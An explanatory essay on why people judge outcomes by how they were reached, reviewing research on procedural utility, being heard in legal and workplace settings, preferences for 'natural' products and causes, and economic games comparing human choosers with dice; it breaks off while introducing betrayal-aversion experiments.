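# Why people judge outcomes by how they were reached: manipulation, natural causes and the belief that advertising does not work on oneself

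## Outcomes, routes and how the two can be told apart

People often judge an outcome partly by how it came about. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, the economist Amartya Sen (2005) gives the example of Natasha, who decides to go out for the evening and does. If the authorities instead ordered her to go out, when she would have gone anyway, she would spend the same evening in the same place, but the order would violate her freedom.

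For decades, psychologists and philosophers have studied how people judge outcomes by the way they were reached, and economists took up the subject later. People who object to one piece of interference accept another, sometimes depending on who is responsible, and many believe that advertising works on other people but hardly at all on themselves. This matters to anyone who needs to know what people want, whether to run a court, sell a product or build a machine that acts on people's behalf. Recording only how much people like each outcome misses part of what they care about, but accepting every complaint about interference will probably introduce some clear mistakes.

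An outcome is the state of affairs that results, described without its history, such as "Natasha is out". The route is how the outcome came about, meaning who or what caused it, by what means and with what intention. A procedural preference is a preference for one route over another when the outcome is the same.

Sen draws nearly the same distinction under different names. In work on rational choice in the 1990s, he separated the culmination outcome, which is the end state alone, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it and who did the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would gladly sit in it if the host led him to it, but he won't rush over and take it, even though the chair is equally comfortable either way. He likes the result better when somebody else has picked it, which is the reverse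 of Natasha's case, so a procedural preference need not be a preference for choosing for oneself.

Whether two outcomes are identical depends on how finely one describes them. Sen compares Gandhi, fasting in protest against British rule, with a starving famine victim. Neither is well nourished, but Gandhi could have eaten. If "could have eaten" belongs in the description of the outcome, the two men have different outcomes and it is not odd to prefer one. Sen recognises that the same problem arises for Natasha, because an order takes away her options, and a plausible account of a person's opportunities would count options. He therefore adds another case, in which the authorities make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes. She then loses both the evening out and her say over it. By comparison, the order to go out seems to involve little more than a loss of process. Leaving history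 out of the outcome altogether, so that having had a choice counts as part of the route, is a convention, but it keeps outcome and route distinct.

### Procedural utility

Economic models usually leave out the route by which an outcome is reached. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) set out to include it in *Introducing Procedural Utility*. They define procedural utility as the well-being people get from living and acting under particular processes, apart from whatever those processes deliver. They trace it to psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, which is the sense that others care about and respect you. In one of their examples, university faculty members are often unhappy about a decision they entirely agree with, because nobody consulted them.

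An economist might object that if consultation makes the professor happy, it is itself an outcome. Frey and colleagues accept that everything people value can be defined as an outcome, but they defend the new category as useful. They compare it with transaction costs, which were costs like any other until economists named them, and which explained a good deal afterwards. That seems a fair reply to economists, who in practice tend to mean money when they talk about outcomes. It leaves open the harder question of whether the professor values consultation for itself. She may feel good about being consulted because she believes it leads to better decisions, in which case she still values the decisions.

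Frey and Stutzer's most persuasive evidence comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how far citizens can launch referendums and vote on them. Foreigners cannot vote, but they live under whatever the voters decide. Using more than 6,000 interviews, Frey and Stutzer found that both citizens and foreigners were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more direct democracy, and that the gain was about three times as large for citizens. They interpret the foreigners' gain as the benefit of better government and the citizens' extra gain as the value of taking part. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because voters may well choose policies that suit themselves. In that case government does not serve the two groups equally well, and controlling for income and employment does not remove the difference.

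Frey and colleagues find a similar gap when they compare employees with the self-employed in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The self-employed report more satisfaction with their work at the same pay and hours, possibly because they like having no boss. But Frey and colleagues say in a note that such a comparison can't hold outcomes perfectly constant, because many features of a job are not recorded in the data.

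In other studies, the route and the outcome change together. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked people in 1986 about a shop that raised the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm, 82% called it unfair. In later surveys on ways of allocating scarce goods, 73% thought a price rise was unfair, while 24% thought the same of first come, first served. But the method of allocation also affects who gets the goods and what they pay, so we can't tell from these results how much of the anger is about procedure.

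### Why anyone would care about the route

Suppose two people each win $10,000 in arbitration. One arbitrator listened carefully to both sides, and the other read a newspaper during the hearing. Most of us would rather have had the one who listened, for at least three reasons.

One reason people care about the route is that it gives them evidence about the outcome. The winner of an arbitration knows how much she was awarded but not how much she deserved. An arbitrator who read a newspaper during the hearing is more likely to have got the sum wrong, so what she saw there helps her judge whether the award was right.

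Another is how she will be treated in future. She may come before the same arbitrator next year, and if he gets away with reading the paper this time, he will probably do it again.

She may also care about the route itself. She may think that an arbitrator owes her a hearing whatever comes of it, even if she knows for certain that the award was correct and that she will never see him again.

Evidence and future treatment are instrumental reasons for caring about the route, because they concern what it reveals or causes. Someone who cares about the route only for these reasons does not disagree with a person who cares only about outcomes. She is just less sure what the outcome is, or is looking further ahead. Her objection should go away once she has the missing facts. If it remains when she has all the facts, it is a procedural preference in the strict sense, and only that kind of objection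 is a reason to include the route in an account of what she ultimately wants. A dislike of the route itself can't be false in the way an instrumental worry can, as when people fear a hidden danger that is not there, although a person might still drop it after thinking it over.

This suggests what a good test looks like:

- The researcher holds the outcome fixed, and the people judging it know that it is fixed.
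- They know everything about the outcome that the route could otherwise have hinted at.
- Nobody in the story will deal with anybody else again, or at least the route makes no difference to how they will.
- Only the route changes.

Any remaining difference in ratings or choices is an estimate of the strict preference. Researchers can also measure its size by finding how much worse an outcome people will accept in exchange for the better route. Frey and colleagues suggest that wages could be used for this, since workers who value the way a firm makes its decisions should be willing to work there for lower pay.

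Natasha's evening meets only some of these conditions. Sen stipulates that going out carries no particular safety risks and that Natasha has judged it, after thought, the ideal thing to do, so we can learn little more about the evening from the order. But he does not stipulate that the authorities will leave her alone tomorrow. Somebody could object to the order solely because authorities with the power to make her go out can also make her stay in.

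Researchers can also ask people why they care how an outcome was reached. *It ain't what you do, it's the way that you do it* (Dolan, Edlin and colleagues, 2007) examined whether each of six characteristics of a fair procedure was important for consequential or non-consequential reasons, using health care rationing as the example. Asking is easy, but it assumes that people know their own reasons. An experiment that removes the instrumental reasons does not need this assumption.

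Researchers also have to choose how good or bad the fixed outcome should be. Across 45 studies, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair procedure typically matters more to people when the outcome is bad. But an unfair procedure can also make a bad outcome easier to bear, because the loser of a rigged contest can blame the organisers instead of himself. The two effects seem to have cancelled out in a sample of British workers, since having a say over pay raised satisfaction as much among the well paid as among the badly paid. Still, a researcher may well find a smaller effect of procedure when the fixed outcome is good than when it is bad, even with the same people.

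### Being heard when it changes nothing

Psychologists have separated these reasons most fully in research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the fairness of the processes that authorities use to reach decisions. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s, and *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews what followed. It opens with New Jersey, which in the 1980s sent car accident suits worth up to $15,000 to short, non-binding arbitration hearings, hoping to reduce its court backlog. The backlog got worse. Private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, because people who would otherwise have settled took the hearing. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

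Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation for why people want a hearing so much, which is that people who control what the judge hears expect a better result. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people look to a procedure for signs of their standing in the group, and that courtesy matters so much because it is one of those signs. Researchers usually contrast this account with the instrumental one, but it does not obviously describe a procedural preference in the strict sense either. If I mind rudeness because it reveals that the group does not value me, I am still treating the rudeness as evidence, though about my standing rather than my award.

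Some experiments partly support the idea that people rely on the procedure as a clue when they lack other information. Lind and Kees van den Bos showed that being heard adds less to people's sense of fairness when they already know whether the authority is trustworthy, when they know what other people received, or when they learn the outcome before they learn about the process. MacCoun notes that the effect rarely disappears under these conditions.

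Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the clearest experiment on this point in 1990. Students did a simulated job, and the experimenter set their workload. One group had no chance to comment. The experimenter told a second group that a demanding schedule was tentative, asked for their opinions, and then announced a final schedule closer to what they wanted. He told a third group that the decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened, and then repeated the original decision in a calm, reassuring tone.

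The second group rated the procedure as fairer than the third did, unsurprisingly, since they had also got an easier schedule out of it. But the third group still rated it as significantly fairer than the students who had said nothing, even though they knew from the experimenter that their words could not win them anything.

People may value being heard for itself, but the results have another possible explanation. The third group felt more in control than the silent group, though the experimenters had already fixed the outcome and the students had no control over it. Some of the rise in fairness ratings may come from this mistake. Lind and his co-authors took this possibility seriously, and warned that people who mistakenly credit themselves with control could call a patently unfair procedure fair. The friendly tone may also have made the experimenter look like a decent person to work for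 over the rest of the session. The experiment rules out the simplest instrumental explanation, that people like speaking because speaking gets results, but it does not isolate the strict preference.

In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the chance to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes from venting. The effect also appears in behaviour, not only in questionnaire answers. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers*, an economic experiment by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017), subordinates treated an authority more kindly if they had been able to state an opinion before it decided, whatever the decision was.

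Skitka and Houston found that people given independent evidence of a defendant's innocence still judged a conviction unfair, even when the prosecution and trial had been conducted properly. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision people favoured the procedure likely to get them the best result, but afterwards they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. It is not clear which of these standards a model of people's preferences should use. MacCoun suggests that the later view may partly be a way of accepting a result people can no longer change, but he also reports the opposing argument that people beforehand overestimate how self-interested they are.

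MacCoun's larger worry is that authorities could exploit this effect. If a hearing makes people content with a decision it cannot affect, an authority can offer the hearing and keep the decision, giving up little. He cites a study of the courts in which a judge and the lawyers in a civil case had worked out a settlement that suited them, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe and had her take the witness chair in an otherwise empty courtroom. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

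MacCoun proposes checking people's beliefs about a procedure against what it really does, though he does not think the desire to be heard is itself a mistake. This check would help with the students, who overestimated their control. The plaintiff's case is harder. If she believed that her testimony could still change the result, the judge took advantage of her error, but she got what she wanted if her aim was to have a judge listen to her.

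Whether the judge manipulated her depends on what manipulation is. The working definition here is influence that people feel is illegitimate because it tricks or pressures a person or bypasses their reasoning. Philosophers dispute the definition. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists threatening to sulk among common examples, and that need not deceive anybody.

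## Spring water with its minerals taken out and put back

Researchers who study food and drink can mostly avoid the complication of future treatment, because they can vary what someone did to a bottle of water without changing the water itself.

The psychologist Paul Rozin (2006), in *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans*, tried this with adults who were waiting alone at Philadelphia's main train station. He gave 97 of them a questionnaire about spring water and gave 99 a questionnaire that included tomato paste. They rated each product's acceptability and naturalness from 0 to 100. For acceptability, 0 meant "not acceptable under any conditions" and 100 meant "completely acceptable". For naturalness, 0 meant something like a plastic toy car and 100 meant something like a tree on a mountain peak that no human has ever visited.

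The water group first rated spring water containing 0.1% minerals. They then imagined that a processing plant removed the minerals, and rated the water again. Finally, they imagined that the plant put the same minerals back. In a second sequence, the spring water started with no minerals, and the plant added some and then removed them. For the tomato paste, the plant either added 1% beet sugar and took it out, or took out 10% of the paste's own sugar and put it back. Each product ended with the same contents it had at the start.

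These were the average ratings:

| Steps | Natural: untouched | After one step | After both | Acceptable: untouched | After one step | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water: minerals removed, then replaced | 96.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 87.4 |
| Water: minerals added, then removed | 94.3 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 82.9 |
| Paste: sugar added, then removed | 89.7 | 76.8 | 70.2 | 93.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
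| Paste: sugar removed, then replaced | 89.7 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 93.3 | 79.9 | 77.2 |

Rozin found that processing alone can make something seem less natural, even if it leaves the contents unchanged. Between the untouched and the restored version, naturalness fell by 29 and 31 points for water and by about 20 and 21 for paste. Acceptability fell less, by 5.5 and 7.9 points for water and 14.5 and 16.1 for paste.

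He also proposed that processing affects how natural people think a product is more than its contents do. To test this, he compared the half-finished product, whose contents had been changed in one step, with the restored product, which had gone through a second step to reverse that change. If people cared mostly about contents, the second step should have raised the naturalness rating. Instead, the restored product always scored lower, by 2 to 7 points.

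The support for this claim is much weaker, though. Only two of the four drops met Rozin's threshold for statistical significance, and none of the matching drops in acceptability did. The changes in content were also tiny. The results suggest that a second round of processing lowers ratings slightly more than reversing a 0.1% or 1% change raises them, but they are little evidence about larger changes. If the plant had first added a large amount of salt, removing it would presumably have raised the ratings. Everybody also rated the versions in the same order, so a gap of a few points could easily come from people feeling that each new step called for a slightly lower number.

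The meaning of "natural" also helps explain the large falls in naturalness ratings. Dictionaries define the word partly by the absence of human involvement, and Scott and Rozin conclude in *Actually, natural is neutral* (2020) that ordinary people use it in much the same way. By that definition, a person who calls the restored water less natural is correctly describing its history, and she may not mind drinking it. The acceptability ratings come closer to measuring preference, and the restored water still scored above 80 on them.

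Ratings of naturalness and acceptability also don't track each other closely. Water lost more naturalness than tomato paste did but less acceptability, which may be because people are used to drinking treated water. Rozin found an average correlation of about 0.56 between the ratings, so naturalness probably explains some of the drop in acceptability, but other things must matter too.

Rozin also asked which two of the three versions were most alike. For water, the largest group of respondents treated the restored version as the odd one out. For paste, the largest group, 47%, chose the version with added sugar as the odd one instead. Many people therefore saw that the restored paste was close to the original, even though respondents on average rated it the least natural of the three.

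### Genes, additives and removals

People object to some kinds of processing more than others. In an earlier study, *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), Rozin asked college students and people in the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural things were before and after various changes. Freezing and other physical changes lowered the ratings less than chemical changes did, and mixing water from different sources lowered them very little. Inserting a gene from another species caused the biggest drop. Domestication caused a much smaller drop, although it changes an animal's genes and appearance far more.

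A cocker spaniel, for example, scored only modestly below a wolf. Rozin later agreed in an interview with New Hope Network that the difference was around 15%. If people were judging by contents, the spaniel should have scored lower than a wolf with one altered gene. Rozin suggests that people dislike the direct intrusion into the genome. He also found that it hardly mattered whether the new gene came from the same species or from a different kingdom, though a later comparison of Americans and Mexicans found a difference between related and distant genes.

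People may also mind additions more than removals. They rate milk with all its fat removed as more natural than milk with a little vitamin D added, even though removing the fat changes the milk more. Rozin's ratings from the train station do not show this pattern. Removing minerals lowered the water's naturalness rating by 27 points, and adding them lowered it by 24. Removing sugar from the paste also lowered its rating slightly more than adding sugar did. But he did not design the questionnaire for this comparison, and the amounts of sugar were different.

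Later experiments matched the amounts added and removed. In one, 152 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated organic milk and orange juice from which a producer had removed an ingredient, or to which the producer had added the same ingredient from another batch. Compared with the untouched drink, removal lowered ratings by about 29 points and addition by about 33. In a similar experiment on dogs and corn, removing a gene lowered ratings by about 45 points and adding one by about 48. Additions therefore had a larger effect than removals, but the difference was small compared with the effect of either change.

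The same researchers asked American adults to rate how natural orange pulp was after it had been removed from juice. The adults rated it as less natural when they read that it was going into another batch of juice, even though nobody had added it to anything yet. Both descriptions were of the same pulp with the same history, and only the plan for it differed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply count the steps a product has been through.

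### The same damage from people and from nature

Human involvement also makes harm seem worse. In four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), people judged the same bad outcome, such as birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after being given the same information about the risks.

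Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute these judgments to the affect heuristic, which means judging a thing's risks and benefits by the feelings it arouses. People who already dislike nuclear power see the same figures as worse. That would be an error, since the figures do not depend on how anyone feels about reactors. It is harder to say whether participants make an error about the birds. When people caused the spill, somebody may have been careless and might be careless again. A participant who calls this spill worse may be judging the whole event, including the carelessness, without getting the number of dead birds wrong.

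Similar results had already come from a survey of 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, who compared ten pairs of misfortunes. One pair was equally severe electrical burns from a lightning strike and from stepping on a fallen power line. More people rated the artificial version as worse in seven pairs, and as more dangerous in nine. But more people thought that lightning was worse than the power line, and that cancer from their genes was worse than cancer from smoking. Across all ten pairs, 97 individuals showed a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, and nobody showed the reverse.

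The scenarios in each pair differed in more than their cause. A hiking accident that breaks your leg is probably less frightening than a car crash that does the same, because the crash might have killed you. The researchers also asked a separate group of 91 people how responsible the victim and the perpetrator were in each case, and how outraged they felt. The preference for natural causes seemed to remain after allowing for these answers, but with only ten scenarios this was a weak check. People also respond to intention when money is at stake, but an oil spill or a fallen power line can be an accident, so intention is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

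Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, reused three of these comparisons in a survey of 301 American adults. They added other pairs, including some with good outcomes, such as two chemically identical vitamins. Many people gave the neutral answer to these questions, as someone who cared only about outcomes would. Across all 24 questions, which also covered general attitudes to nature, respondents tended to favour nature, and only 15% had an average score at or below neutral.

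Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, asked 531 people in Germany how much they agreed with ideas from the Romantic period, such as that nature would be in ideal balance without humans. People who agreed more strongly tended to see greater risks in man-made hazards such as preservatives and genetically modified food. The link with perceived risk from natural hazards, such as lightning and falls on mountain hikes, was significantly weaker. The man-made and natural hazards were quite different dangers, so the study did not hold the outcome fixed while varying its cause.

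In the survey's questions about climate policy, respondents said how far they agreed that we are morally obliged to reduce carbon dioxide even if our contribution has no measurable effect. The average answer was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, and people with a more Romantic view of nature were more likely to support such measures. Taken literally, agreeing with the statement means supporting an action for reasons other than its results. But some respondents may have doubted that the effect would be zero, or hoped that other countries would follow.

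According to *Belief in a Just What?*, a paper on where people think justice comes from, disasters prompt more altruism and community support when people attribute them to nature than when they attribute them to other people. If so, two towns with the same losses could receive different amounts of help because of what caused the damage.

### Contagion, disbelief and safety

In work published in 2004, Rozin and several co-authors tried to remove the practical reasons for preferring natural products. They asked undergraduates and a representative sample of American adults about natural and artificial foods and medicines. Most people who preferred the natural version still did after reading that the two were equally healthy or effective, and a majority still did after reading that they were chemically identical. Rozin adds that people usually give practical reasons first, but many, when challenged,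 say that natural is "just better".

This looks like a procedural preference in the strict sense, as long as people believe the researcher's claim that the two products are identical. A person who thinks the synthetic vitamin is worse is not comparing two equal outcomes. Rozin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Li and Chapman as evidence that most Americans do not believe such claims.

The same objection applies to the train station study, and the wording of the questionnaire strengthens it. Respondents read that the restored water had 0.1% minerals, like the original, but not that the plant had left nothing else behind. For the paste, they read only that the amount of beet sugar was the same. They could have wondered about residues from the equipment, and that worry might account for a drop of 5 to 16 points in acceptability. It would be a reasonable worry, because most people know that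 factories sometimes contaminate food, and the respondents had no laboratory report to check.

Disbelief can be reasonable outside experiments too. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use*, a review of the main psychedelic compound in certain mushrooms, describes a survey of 6,379 people by Syed and co-authors. Three quarters preferred psilocybin from a natural source, and about half thought that the source of a psychedelic changes its effects. Mushrooms also contain related compounds, so a mushroom differs chemically from a dose of pure synthetic psilocybin. There is too little human research to know whether those compounds make any difference to people. Still, the respondents may have preferred a natural source because they expected different effects, and not because of the psilocybin's history.

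A stranger explanation is contagion, psychologists' term for the belief that brief contact can pass on a lasting quality ("once in contact, always in contact"). People would then see the restored water as different from the original because they believe the plant and its workers have left something in it that no test would detect. Rozin raises this possibility. It would mean that people care about the water's contents after all, but are wrong about what they are.

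If contagion is at work, the amount of contact should matter much less than whether there was any. This roughly matches how 194 American adults rated the naturalness of organic milk and orange juice with added calcium, fat or vitamin C. Adding 5% of an ingredient lowered ratings by about 21 points. Adding 15% lowered them by only about 4 points more, and adding the 15% in three steps over three days, instead of all at once, lowered them by another 5. The effect of the extra steps suggests that people also paid attention to the amount of processing.

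The same figures have a simpler explanation. If "natural" just means that nobody has interfered, the first interference matters most because something untouched, such as a bottle of milk, can lose that status only once. This holds whether or not anyone believes in an invisible residue. The ratings fit both explanations, and only contagion involves a false belief, so the ratings don't show that people are making a mistake.

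Scott, Rozin and Small, in *Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives* (2020), argue that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that natural products are safer but weaker. Safety should matter more to someone trying to stay healthy, and strength to someone already ill. They asked 1,004 Americans about preventing or curing nine problems, from vitamin deficiency to stained clothes. The natural product was more popular for prevention than for cure in all nine cases, though the average difference was modest (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). When Scott and colleagues described the natural product as the riskier and stronger one, people liked it more for curing than for preventing.

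The reversal is good evidence that expected results account for part of the preference. They may not account for all of it, because the experiment explains why the preference is stronger in one situation than another, not why it exists. In another study by the same researchers, the gap between preventing and curing shrank when people were thinking about morality instead of safety and strength.

Choices with real products raise the same problem. *People overwhelmingly choose “natural” products, from chocolate to drugs* (Dolan, 2024) describes four experiments by Brian Meier and his co-authors. They offered students two drinks that would supposedly improve their strength, and 84% chose the one labelled natural, although both were water. Among students who agreed to test a blood-clotting drug through a finger prick, 73% chose the natural version, though the researchers never gave them any drug.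 Unlike answers to a questionnaire, these choices show people acting on their preference. But no one told the students that the two products were identical, so they may have been choosing what they thought was safer.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers offered passers-by a free sticker, and 66% took one made with natural ink. Safety is hardly an issue with a sticker, but people rated the natural stickers as more appealing and of higher quality, so they may still have thought they were getting a better product.

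In their review *The naturalness bias*, Meier, Dillard and Lappas (2026) list beliefs about safety as one cause of the preference and suggest that scepticism about science may be another. They also report that some people say they would choose a natural drug even when it is objectively less safe or less effective. This is better evidence for a strict preference than a choice between equals, because these people appear willing to give up some safety or effectiveness. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they believe the figures, though, since someone who distrusts the science may not think they are giving up anything.

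### Whether natural things really are better

Scott and Rozin argue that people who prefer natural things because they expect them to be safer are mistaken. Nature did not evolve for our benefit, they write, so there is no reason to expect natural products in general to be good for us.

Much of their evidence concerns dangers that people overlook. Plants make their own pesticides to fend off insects and fungi, and these make up 99.99% by weight of the pesticides we eat. In tests, these natural pesticides cause cancer at about the same rate as commercial ones. Ephedra, a shrub that companies put into herbal weight-loss remedies in the 1990s, was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States before the government banned it. Supplements still send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year, and they are exempt from the rules for medicines partly because people assume that natural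 products are safe.

Some of the beliefs behind the preference are false. Respondents in the survey by Rozin and colleagues estimated on average that 61% of deaths have natural causes, while the researchers' estimate was 92%. People who had been through a natural disaster, or whose friends or family had, thought just as well of nature as everyone else. But people did take some evidence into account. Only a quarter of respondents agreed that natural medicines usually work better than artificial ones, and in an earlier experiment, information about the poor safety of natural drugs reduced people's preference for them.

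A defender of the preference could say that "natural" is a rough label for things with a long record, since we have eaten tomatoes for centuries but inserted genes into them for only a few decades. Scott and Rozin reply that anything new might have unexpected effects, and that the same fear could have blocked antibiotics and water filtration. This shows that caution can do harm, but not that a long record is worthless as evidence. Their advice to judge each product individually is sound for a regulator, but a shopper with forty products in her basket needs a rule of thumb, even though choosing what is natural would have wrongly reassured people about ephedra.

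Some people may object to the interference itself, whatever its consequences. Most American opponents of genetically modified food agree that they would oppose it however great the benefits and however small the risks. Scott and Rozin suspect that many of them don't mean this literally, only that consequences matter little to them. Other psychologists, including Edward Royzman and Corey Cusimano, have raised more serious doubts about whether such answers show a moral objection that ignores consequences. If some opponents do mean it literally, better information about pesticides and poisons would give them no reason to change their minds.

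## The same payoff decided by a person, by dice or by oneself

Experiments with money mostly avoid the problem that people may not believe two outcomes are the same. A shopper can suspect that a synthetic vitamin contains something the label leaves out, but ten francs buy the same groceries whoever decided to give them to her. Economists have therefore built games in which the payoffs stay the same and only who or what chooses them changes.

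In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) had 112 students in Zurich play the moonlighting game. Two players, A and B, each start with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc apiece. A moves first and can take up to 6 points from B or give her up to 6, in which case the experimenter triples the gift. B can then reward A by giving him up to 18 of her own points, or punish him by spending up to 6 points, each of which takes 3 points from him. They play only once, so rewarding or punishing A costs B money and brings her nothing, and a purely selfish B would do neither.

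In 33 pairs, A chose his own move. In the other 23, the experimenter threw two ten-sided dice in front of B, and the roll determined what A took or gave. People may resent dice that are loaded against them, so Falk and colleagues matched the odds to the choices of real players in an earlier experiment. For example, A had a 24% chance of giving the full 6 points and a 7% chance of taking 6. They also showed these odds to the Bs who faced a human chooser, so that both groups would expect the same moves.

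Each B wrote down in advance what she would do after every one of A's 13 possible moves. This is how much her answers would have changed A's income, in points:

| A's move | A chose: average | A chose: median | Dice chose: average | Dice chose: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −9 | −1.43 | 0 |
| Takes 4 | −5.97 | −6 | −1.52 | 0 |
| Takes 2 | −2.97 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Nothing | −0.88 | 0 | −0.78 | 0 |
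| Gives 2 | 1.73 | 3 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Gives 4 | 4.58 | 6 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Gives 6 | 6.55 | 9 | 1.39 | 0 |

When A chose the move, the median B took 9 points from A if A had taken 6, and gave A 9 if A had given 6. When dice decided the move, the median B did nothing, whatever the move was. In a straight-line fit to all the answers, each extra point A gave improved B's treatment of A by about 1.2 points when A chose and about 0.3 when dice decided.

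In the dice group, 30% of Bs (7 people) never rewarded or punished, whereas everyone facing a human chooser did so at least once. Some Bs in both groups gave answers too erratic to classify. Of the Bs facing a human chooser, 76% rewarded or punished in a recognisable way, compared with 39% of those facing dice. The groups were small, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

B knew exactly how each move affected both players' payoffs and would not play with A again, so neither hidden information about the outcome nor worry about future treatment explains much of this gap. In the studies of food and disasters, human involvement mostly made things seem worse, but here it made a loss seem worse and a gift seem better. A model that only subtracted something whenever a person had interfered would therefore get half of the table wrong.

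Several earlier experiments had found little sign that people reward good intentions. Falk and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. For example, players in some of those experiments could be more or less generous but could not hurt each other, so a generous choice may not have stood out. A reward also often increased the total amount of money in the game, which some people like to do regardless of how the other player has acted. In the moonlighting game, a reward only moves points from one player to the other.

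One weakness is that B answered in advance. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) reported the same 30% and zero in an earlier version of the work, *Testing Theories of Fairness*. They argued that answering in advance could not distort the comparison because both groups did it, but by 2008 a referee had persuaded them that it could. People might get angry at bad luck only when it happens to them, while just imagining an unfair person might be enough to make them angry. In that case the experiment would make the difference between people and dice look too large.

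### Fair payoffs or fair intentions

Economists had already explained much of the generosity and spite in such games without mentioning intentions. Ernst Fehr, one of the designers of the Zurich experiment, published a well-known model of this kind with Klaus Schmidt in 1999. In their model, people care about their own money but also dislike unequal payoffs. With two players, B's utility is

U = x_B − α × max(x_A − x_B, 0) − β × max(x_B − x_A, 0)

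where x_A and x_B are the final payoffs. The weight α measures how much B minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead.

Suppose A takes 6 points. He now has 18 and B has 6, so she is 12 behind and her utility is 6 − 12α. If she spends one point on punishment, she falls to 5 and he falls to 15. She is then 10 behind, and her utility is 5 − 10α. She gives up one point but loses 2α less to inequality, so the punishment is worthwhile if α is greater than one half. The same is true of every further point, so above that threshold B should spend all 6, which leaves both players with nothing.

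Of the 33 Bs facing a human chooser, 22 said they would punish him for taking 6 points, compared with 5 of the 23 facing dice. The calculation doesn't include who chose the move, and B is 12 points behind either way. It therefore implies that similar shares would punish in both groups, unless the groups happened to contain very different people.

The model also fits people's behaviour towards human choosers poorly. Only nine of those 33 Bs would have spent all 6 points, and many chose an amount in between. Economists could fix this by letting the dislike of inequality grow faster as the gap widens, but the formula would still have no term for the chooser. Rewards raise a different problem. If A gives 6, he has 6 left and B has 30. Each point she hands back lowers her payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, so the model predicts that she will reward him if β is greater than one half. Fehr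 and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so anyone who rewards should also punish. But 21% of the Bs facing a human chooser rewarded and never punished.

Other economists, beginning with Matthew Rabin in 1993, built models in which people respond only to intentions. In these models, B judges how kind a move is by comparing it with the other moves A could have made. If the dice decide, A has no choice and can't be kind or unkind, so B should keep her money every time.

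Nine of the 23 Bs in the dice group did not. Eight of them would have shared some of their good luck with A, and five would have punished him for a result the dice decided. On average, B's response still rose slightly with the size of the gift. This evidence is weaker than that against the Fehr–Schmidt model, because the slope was significant only at the 10% level. Still, it suggests that some people care about unequal payoffs even when no one intended them. Falk and colleagues conclude that a model needs to include both intentions and unequal payoffs, and that Falk and Fischbacher's model, which combines them, fits the results best.

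David Levine, and separately Gary Charness and Rabin, proposed instead that B learns from A's choice what kind of person A is. Someone who takes 6 points is probably unkind, and B may care less about an unkind person's income. When dice choose, B learns nothing about A's character. On this account, how the payoff was reached is still evidence, but about A rather than the payoff. This can explain most of the difference between the groups, but not the four Bs who both rewarded and punished when the dice chose. Someone who records only payoffs will mispredict B whichever account is right.

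If B judges a move by its alternatives, she should react differently to the same human choice depending on what else was possible. Falk and colleagues had tested this separately with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could always offer a split of 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. When his only other option was an even split, 44% of responders rejected the 8 and 2 split. When his only other option was to keep all 10, 9% rejected it. A person made the same offer in both cases, and only the alternative he turned down differed.

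B's judgement therefore depends on what she believes A's options were, and she can be wrong. Falk and colleagues point out that politicians and business leaders like to say "there is no alternative" when they do something unpopular, since people find it hard to blame someone who had no choice. If an alternative did exist, the people who forgave the decision were misled, and their acceptance is a poor guide to what they would think if they knew. Their error is in what they believed about the options, not in wanting to hold people responsible only for what they could have avoided.

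### Demanding better odds from people than from an urn

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed in *Trust, risk and betrayal* that people also object to letting someone else decide their payoff, because being betrayed hurts more than losing the same money by chance. Demanding better odds for this reason is called betrayal aversion.

In their trust game, a player can take a safe $10, which also gives a stranger $10, or take a risk and let the stranger decide what they both get. If she is trustworthy, they get $15 each. If she betrays him, he gets $8 and she gets $22. A second game has the same payoffs for both people, but a marble drawn from an urn, not the stranger, determines the outcome of the risky choice. A third game also uses the urn but has no stranger.

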